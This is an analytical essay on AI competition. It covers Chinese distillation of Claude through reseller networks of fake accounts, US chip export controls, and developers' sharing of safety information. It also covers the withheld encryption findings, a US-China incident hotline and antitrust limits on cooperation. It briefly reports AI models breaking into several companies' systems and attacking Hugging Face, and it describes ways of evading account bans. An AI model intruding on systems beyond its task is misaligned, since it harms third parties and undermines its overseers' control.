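The influence of competition is easiest to see in developers' written promises. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause, and OpenAI reserved the right to respond to careless rivals. The evidence is much less clear on whether competition has changed how much testing developers do, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would behave without Anthropic and Google.

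Even evidence that a developer has become more careful is hard to interpret. Suppose stricter rules now delay an OpenAI model by two months, but OpenAI would have waited six months if it had no competitors. It would then be more careful than it used to be, but still less careful than it would be without competition. Conversely, a developer might test less than it did last year because its tests had become more efficient, rather than because of competition.

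An experiment could supply part of the missing comparison. Every player in Fernández Domingos and Han's game had an opponent, so the results can't show how people would behave alone. Another group could play without opponents, earning money for progress under the same risks. If those players chose Unsafe much less often, that would be good evidence that rivalry itself encourages risk-taking, at least among volunteers playing for small sums.

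For real companies, the best substitute would be to follow one developer as its lead grew and shrank. If Anthropic tested its models for eight weeks when it was comfortably ahead and for three weeks when OpenAI was about to overtake it, competition would be the obvious explanation. This comparison would require developers to publish when they began and finished testing each model, and how many people and chips they used. It would also require many releases, because one change in the lead usually coincides with other events. For example, Moonshot's surprise release of Kimi K3 came soon after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and just before Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies. Any change in American developers' testing that summer could have had several causes.

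Internal records could be more revealing than release dates. A message in which a manager shortened a test because a competitor was about to launch, or refused to shorten it, would be direct evidence of whether competition affected the decision. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to see such decisions as developers made them, if their agreements let them report the reasons as well as the results.

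## Can rivals be kept from frontier technology?

Withholding technology from a rival gives the leader time to be careful only if the rival cannot get it another way. In 2026 Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's answers, rented American chips abroad and, according to a US official, used smuggled ones. Over the same months the Chinese government refused hundreds of thousands of chips that the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

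### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed attempts to copy their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer, to three accused Chinese developers. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. The three developers mainly wanted Claude's skills in coding, using software tools and reasoning step by step.

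Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically, and had hidden their identity by going through other companies' services. Google's security researchers found similar attempts on Gemini and said they had become more common over the previous year. Both accounts appear in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a legal argument for sanctions.

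To get round Anthropic's ban on Chinese users, the developers used resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

The copying grew after February. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of it in a letter. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic (2026) counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, more than nine times the total for all three companies in the first disclosure. It said Alibaba had used them to train three generations of its Qwen models. DeepSeek had 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times its earlier total. Anthropic has cited these findings in asking for penalties on distillation and tighter chip controls. In July it told American officials that copying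 was rapidly closing the gap, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

The counts overstate how much training data the companies collected, because some of the traffic was closer to reselling. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. Although Anthropic had banned Chinese users, one customer who was probably connected to the Chinese army used Claude to analyse surveillance footage of a single person, believing it was Kimi.

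Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it gives only to selected users. Withholding a model from the public therefore seems to work better than banning customers by country, but it means giving up most of the model's sales.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Anthropic linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other American companies had seen the same people active on their own services. Anthropic describes these records in its reports but does not include them, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

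In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google keep separate records, so it is unlikely that they and Anthropic are all wrong about whether distillation happens. All four companies have a commercial interest in the matter, though, and the Chinese government denies the accusations.

The exact number for each company is less certain because resellers serve several developers at once. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba. An independent auditor with access to the logs of two or three American developers could check the totals and which companies were named without publishing any customer's data.

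### How much ability a copy gains

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. A model trained on Claude's full written reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained only on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The first model therefore repaired 43 more faults.

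This explains why developers hide their models' reasoning from users. It doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude, because that depends on how well the model could write code before it was trained on Claude's answers. A model that started at 70% would have gained little from the summaries, while one that started at 40% would have gained a lot.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brought large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also believes those companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Just Security is more cautious. It says the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill being copied and how well the copying company can use the data.

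Moonshot's models come closer to American ones in coding than in science, as one would expect if the company had copied coding skills. But a company might also be strong in coding because customers pay for it and because a computer can check whether a program works, which makes coding easier to train without another model to learn from.

Many people concluded from the reported training cost of DeepSeek's R1, about $6 million, that China had found a much cheaper way to build strong models. David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation to learn from OpenAI's models. If he was right, the $6 million excludes what OpenAI spent on those models, and R1 is weaker evidence that a company with few chips can reach the frontier by itself.

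### Do copies lose the safeguards?

Anthropic says its safeguards "do not transfer" to a distilled model. Some can't, because they are separate programs on Anthropic's servers that check requests and replies. Others come from training Claude to refuse certain requests. A distilled model could learn to refuse from Claude's answers, but a company that wants coding skill has little reason to keep Claude's refusals in the training data.

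A company that copies another company's model decides which behaviour to keep. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways Chinese censors would accept, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. A company that can copy this sort of caution could also copy caution about biological weapons.

Dangerous skills may spread even when nobody sets out to copy them. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. If so, Anthropic could not prevent this by blocking only dangerous questions.

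A distilled model can still be safe. Like a model trained from scratch, it has whatever safeguards its developer adds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, the maker of GLM, of copying American models' hacking skills, yet Zhipu and Moonshot have both taken more precautions with their latest models. The particular danger of distillation is that a company can acquire abilities much faster than it builds the safety staff and tests to go with them.

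### Anthropic's defences

In October 2026 Anthropic said new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the figure refers to Claude's written reasoning, the most valuable part of that data. The company limits how new accounts can use that reasoning, blocks requests meant to extract it, and has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

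A 99% reduction in exchanges may still leave enough to be useful. Alibaba would have kept about 1.5 million of its 151 million exchanges, ten times as many as DeepSeek had in the February disclosure. A student model probably learns more from the first exchanges than from the last ones, so losing 90% of the data may reduce the benefit by less than 90%.

Distillers can also move to less protected models, and Xu reports Anthropic's warning that they will do so unless other developers defend their models. This is another collective action problem, because distillers are often paying customers, and a competitor that accepted their business would earn the money and lose only part of its lead. Anthropic says it turned away a meaningful amount of revenue, involving trillions of tokens. A trillion tokens of output would cost $50 million at the July price of Claude Fable, although distillers mostly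 used cheaper models.

Efforts to keep rivals out also hurt honest users. Anthropic now charges for requests that its filters block, including those blocked by mistake, which it puts at under 0.1%. Google had earlier stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning, probably because it feared distillation. Some prominent early research on reasoning had relied on that output, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research.

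### Chips that Washington allowed and Beijing refused

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and has both tightened and loosened the rules since then. Nvidia is not allowed to sell its Blackwell chips there. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing applications case by case for sales of the H200, which is one generation older. It also imposed a 25% tariff on the H200 chips, which pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

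The U.S. Commerce Department then quickly approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Records from a House committee list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the government approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

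Very few of those chips had arrived by the summer. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it let in H200s only under its own import licences. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James adds that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

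Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, more than twice the reported value of all the advanced chips DeepSeek had when it released R1. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

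2026 is a poor year for judging American chip controls, because the Chinese government itself caused part of any shortage of computing power among Chinese developers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

In February 2026 a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Just Security. The accusation has no published proof, but smuggling enough chips for one company is plausible, as Amodei accepted in 2025. Just Security also reports that Chinese companies have stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, bought them through front companies and carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia.

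Renting chips was easier, since it was legal for most of this period. The controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained in June that China could get round the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". The Cloud Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican John Moolenaar, would let cloud companies report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department but not require them to, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres went further.

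Congress is also close to turning the chip rules into law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last committee chairman whose consent the act needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. By 8 December the House version of the bill contained the act and two others on chips and chipmaking machines, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

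The Overwatch Act would write the administration's existing restrictions into law, its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s. The act would mainly stop a president from conceding Blackwell chips in a trade deal, which matters because Trump agreed to the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping.

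### What a lead in chips should be worth

Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. The most careful measurements of 2026 come from CAISI and UK AISI, because official testers can use questions that no developer has trained on. Raschka's estimate of a shorter gap relies on public scores. None of these estimates is much above seven months, so the gap has stayed fairly steady or narrowed during four years of chip controls.

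A rough calculation shows how long a shortage of computing power might delay a Chinese developer. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. If a Chinese developer has 5.3 times less computing power than its American rival, it can match the rival's newest model once that cost has fallen by a factor of 5.3, which takes about 14 months. If its own computing power also doubles every year, it needs about ten months.

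| | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Expected, if Chinese computing power stays the same | 14 |
| Expected, if Chinese computing power doubles every year | 10 |
| Average since 2023 | 7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | 8 |
| UK AISI, recent open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |

Chinese developers are closer to American ones than their share of the world's chips would suggest. Distillation and smuggling could account for the difference, as could chips rented abroad if the Federal Reserve counted chips by location. There are also innocent explanations. American companies publish some of their research, and knowing that a method works saves followers from trying others that don't. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, so a Chinese company can make up part of the difference by concentrating on one large training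 run. The estimate that costs fall fourfold a year is also one executive's guess. If they fell tenfold, the expected gap would be only nine months, even without new chips.

### Do controls slow China down or push it forward?

Supporters of the controls can point to Moonshot's warning that losing overseas data centres would at least double the time between its major releases. Companies would also have little reason to buy smuggled Blackwells if Chinese chips were nearly as good. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" in its effort to overtake the United States. Anthropic adds that distillation also needs chips, because the copying company still has to train a model on the answers it collects.

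Opponents reply that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Before 2022, Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and Chinese chipmakers struggled to find large customers. Those chipmakers now have a protected market, which James says they dominate. Beijing kept limiting imports after Washington eased its rules, so ending the controls might not make China dependent on Nvidia again. The Chinese government has criticised the controls while benefiting from them politically. In July it denounced the measures in the American defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

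The two arguments are compatible, because the Chinese government and Chinese companies want different things. A company like Alibaba wants the best chips now, but the government is willing to let it fall behind for a few years if that gives Chinese chipmakers the customers they need. Controls can therefore slow Chinese developers in 2027 but leave them less vulnerable in 2035.

The controls are helping to create a Chinese chip industry, and how much that matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes as soon as Amodei expects, a Chinese industry that catches up in the 2030s will be too late to change the outcome. The estimate of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites also suggests Chinese production isn't catching up with Nvidia's yet. Someone who expects AI to develop gradually over decades has much more reason to worry about China's chip industry.

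Opponents also argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. It probably does, but when DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with half the computing power, American developers can use it too, and they have more chips to use it on. The efficiency gains would cancel out the controls only if Chinese companies kept their discoveries secret, and most of them publish.

### What the US government has done about distillation

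The American government has mostly issued warnings. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote a memorandum on distillation, and intelligence agencies published an advisory in September. By mid-October the executive branch still had no comprehensive policy on the subject, according to Zhou.

Congress has moved more slowly on distillation than on chips. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen argued that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. A bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In August two senators proposed four bills that would, among other things, have the government track China's AI capabilities (IANS,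 2026, *US senators target China tech loopholes*), which would at least improve measurements of the gap.

The president could act without any of these bills. Just Security proposes that the government use its existing powers in three steps and state at each step what the Chinese companies would have to do for it to relent.

| Step | Main power | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List | American firms need a licence to send them controlled goods, and the government normally refuses | Doesn't stop them from renting chips or setting up new subsidiaries |
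| 2 | Declare a national emergency over the copying of American AI | Bars American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and penalises resellers and individual staff | Foreign cloud companies can still serve them |
| 3 | Full financial sanctions | Cuts off the companies and firms they own, and threatens foreign businesses that help them | Disrupts everyone who uses their models and invites retaliation |

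For the first step, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens American security or foreign policy. Criminal charges would be harder to bring. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. Using fake accounts might break computer crime law, but the United States could rarely arrest anyone in China.

Zhipu's case gives little reason to think that the first step would stop distillation. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to copy Claude's reasoning. Another rule against dealing with a company would do little to stop it if it already uses false names. The listing may still have reduced the number of chips that Zhipu could use to train on what it copied.

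The third step, sanctions, could hurt the United States. China dominates the processing of heavy rare earths, which American industry needs, and has restricted exports of critical minerals before. Sanctions could also end the few conversations about safety between American experts and Chinese developers, so Just Security recommends exempting those conversations.

### Watching the gap after access is cut

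Events in the autumn of 2026 created a rough test of whether rivals can be kept from frontier technology. Anthropic limited access to Claude's reasoning for accounts opened after 31 August and reported a sharp fall in distillation in October. In November the Commerce Department restricted rented computing power abroad, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s. If these limits work, rivals should fall further behind during 2027.

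If Anthropic keeps its pace and Moonshot advances at half that speed, the gap would grow by half a day each day, from 93 days in December 2026 to about nine months a year later. Half speed is one reading of Moonshot's warning about its release schedule. If the gap instead stayed near three months, either the restrictions would have made little difference or Moonshot would have found a way round them.

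An open-weight model's lag grows every day until its developer releases a better one, so the timing of measurements could easily mislead. K3.1 Pro was about 53 days behind when it came out in late October and 93 days behind by early December, without any change in Moonshot's abilities. A rising lag in the spring of 2027 might therefore mean only that Moonshot had not yet released its next model. Testers should compare the lag on the day of each release and wait for at least two or three releases before drawing conclusions, because the first might depend on data and chips that Moonshot obtained before the restrictions.

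The restrictions came so close together that a wider gap alone would not be enough to tell which one had worked, but comparing Chinese developers could help. If losing Claude's answers mattered most, Alibaba should slow down more than a developer that had copied little, and coding should suffer more than other skills. If losing rented chips mattered most, companies with large data centres in China should do better than Moonshot. This comparison requires figures that are not yet public, such as how many exchanges each company still obtains from all American developers and how much computing power it rents. American developers and cloud companies have those figures, and the Commerce Department could collect and publish the totals.

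## What competition does to the sharing of safety information

Keeping rivals from frontier technology means keeping secrets, including some about safety. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a dangerous flaw in Claude, it also tells its closest competitor something about Claude. How much a developer gives up this way depends on what it shares.

### Four kinds of information

| Kind | Who gains if a developer shares it | What the developer loses | Does it help a rival build faster? |
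|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and incidents | Other developers, and anyone an attack or accident would harm | Little if the threat comes from outside, but some of its reputation if the accident was its own | Hardly |
| Safety methods | Everyone whom other developers' models could harm | The advantage of a safer product | Sometimes |
| Test results | Customers, governments and other developers' safety staff | Secrecy about weaknesses and coming releases | A little |
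| Capability findings | Other developers, and defenders if they hear before attackers do | Part of its lead | Yes |

AI developers can easily share lists of fake accounts. OpenAI, for example, can use Anthropic's list to close fake accounts on its own service, and it learns nothing from the list about how to train a better model. Accidents are harder to admit, because a competitor's sales staff can quote the admission to customers.

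Safety methods sometimes also make a model more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The same technique later helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

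Developers lose little by sharing test results once a model is on sale, since rivals can test it themselves. Before release, the results would show rivals how strong the model is and roughly when it will appear. Findings about a model's capabilities are the hardest to share, because a competitor may want the same facts that alarm a safety researcher. For example, a report on how a model found a new way into a network helps defenders block it, but also gives other developers an example to train on.

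### Sharing against a common rival

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to exchange information about Chinese attempts to distil their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The article calls this a "rare collaboration".

The three companies have good reason to pool what they know, because doing so lets them all catch distillers who move from one company to another without any of them having to admit a mistake. Urwin (2026), in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, wrote that they seemed to have put their own ambitions aside to face "a shared foe". He also expects more alliances in which a few companies pool resources to the detriment of everyone else.

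The public gains only if a longer American lead makes AI development safer, which is much less certain.

The Forum's members also share information about flaws in their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of shared information, one of which covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms. These warnings are useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But only members take part in the exchange, so Moonshot, which isn't a member, gets no private warning of a flaw that Kimi may share.

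### Sharing their own failures

American developers began cooperating for reasons other than opposing a Chinese rival. In the summer of 2025, about seven months before Bloomberg reported the distillation exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they hoped to find problems their own tests had missed.

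OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse in simulations, but judged o3 better aligned than its own models. Reporting the second result suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to embarrass a competitor. But every model in the exchange was already public, so a bad result could no longer delay a launch.

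By August 2026 developers had more serious failures to discuss, and OpenAI described its own failure alone but joined its competitors in warning about an outside threat. It said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' July attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter called for "collective action" and warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

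In mid-September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to cooperation between airlines. American pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and regulators usually don't penalise them for honest errors reported there.

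AI developers have no comparable protection. When Amazon told officials about a jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic lost its best public model for nearly three weeks. A developer that expects to lose a model when a flaw is reported has a reason to keep quiet about its own flaws and report only its rivals'.

These cases suggest that companies share information most readily when it embarrasses none of them and all of them can use it at once. Information about a common rival meets both conditions, but so does information about criminal hackers. The sample is small, and it may make developers look less candid than they are, because a company that privately tells a competitor about its own accident is unlikely to announce that it did.

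### The encryption findings

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had decided to keep most of the discovery secret. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

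The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest American standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

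Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained in detail how Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the details were far more useful to cryptographers than to thieves. The details could also have helped Anthropic's competitors, so their publication suggests that protecting its lead wasn't the company's main reason for silence in December.

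Security researchers who find a flaw often tell only the maker of the faulty program at first, allow time for a repair, commonly 90 days, and then publish. The joint statement sets no date for publication. No single maker can repair a weakness in mathematics, so every bank, hospital and government has to replace its own systems.

Outsiders have to guess how much danger they are in. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a hospital deciding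 which system to replace first needs to know more than that. Bitcoin owners also had to guess, because the joint statement does not reveal whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

Secrecy will probably protect people for months rather than years. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too. If the best Chinese developers are three to eight months behind, one of them might make similar discoveries between March and August 2027. That range is rough. The American discoveries date from some time before December, which would make it earlier, but they came from unreleased models, which may be further ahead than public ones and so could make it later. The two companies' own deadline of mid-2027 falls within the range.

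This illustrates how a lead can improve safety. Each month that other developers can't find the weaknesses gives defenders another month to replace their systems. But the extra time helps only organisations that know they need to hurry, so the companies had to disclose something.

Telling the American government about a weakness first would help the NSA intercept foreign communications as well as protect American ones, because other countries wouldn't know about the weakness. Chinese officials have little reason to assume that the agency will use the findings only for defence. If they respond by searching harder for weaknesses themselves, the secrecy that protects American banks will also intensify the race between the two governments.

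### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

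Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Anthropic's models accidentally broke into three companies' systems that year. If one of the three had been a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack. US officials could have quickly called to explain what had happened without revealing anything about how Claude works.

The agreement is much narrower than the cooperation on AI safety that Trump rejected that autumn. He was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that in mid-November neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a clear threshold,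 each government can decide that an embarrassing incident isn't serious enough to report. The temptation to withhold a report will be greatest when an accident reveals that a model can do something the other side didn't know was possible.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes his view that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

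The Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to chips on 16 November, and the presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later. Rendall and colleagues fear that denying rivals technology destroys cooperation, but denial and narrow safety agreements can evidently coexist, at least for a few days. Amodei wants both, and he has welcomed the hotline. However, neither government gave up much by agreeing to keep humans in charge of its weapons. An exchange of unreleased test results would require far more trust, so it would be a much better test of whether denial destroys cooperation.

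### What antitrust law allows

American developers that want to cooperate also face antitrust risk. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the risk is greater when they discuss products than when they discuss attackers.

1. A company that acts alone has made no agreement. OpenAI can shelve a model, and Anthropic can publish a safety method, without consulting anyone.
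2. Companies can usually share information about threats, because a list of fake accounts doesn't affect what they sell or when. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.
3. Sharing test results for unreleased models is riskier. If OpenAI knows that Anthropic's next model is weak and two months away, it can delay its own without losing customers, and so can Anthropic.
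4. A joint limit on speed is the riskiest. If both companies agree to release their models later, customers wait longer for a better product while paying the same subscription.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that developers who agree to slow down together need to know about each other's unreleased AI systems to check that nobody is cheating. But a court could see sharing this information as a way to avoid competing.

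Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. A joint safety standard might pass if it made customers more willing to buy AI. It is much less clear that a court could count a lower risk of catastrophe for people who aren't customers as a benefit.

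In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a defence similar to Askell and colleagues' argument that competition leads AI developers to neglect safety. An engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Askell and colleagues' argument could therefore be correct and still fail in court as a defence of a private agreement.

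### The subscribers' suit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

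The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, because an executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still keep racing until it does. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because it indicates that three of the four companies had been talking for weeks before the essay appeared. Much would then depend on what they discussed. Comparing ways to stop a model from escaping its test environment would be ordinary safety work, but agreeing on release dates would not.

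Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage cooperation, because the companies have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages. A defendant that loses owes three times the damage it caused.

### A waiver, an exemption or advice

Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay. He wanted the government to mediate safety talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The two positions are compatible if the companies begin by sharing safety methods and information about threats, and conflict only if Altman thinks the companies can also agree on a speed limit without a waiver, which he doesn't say in his reply.

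In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller agrees that existing law gives developers more room than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the companies, go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. They sought to attach it to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption would make it safer for companies to discuss accidents as well as distillation, but it would not cover a joint decision to build more slowly.

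Officials have been suspicious of anything broader. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

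Their suspicion is reasonable for a joint slowdown, which could preserve the leaders' positions and save them money, but less so for sharing threat data. A company that wanted to slow down but feared doing so alone would welcome either regulation or an exemption, so asking for both isn't a sign of insincerity.

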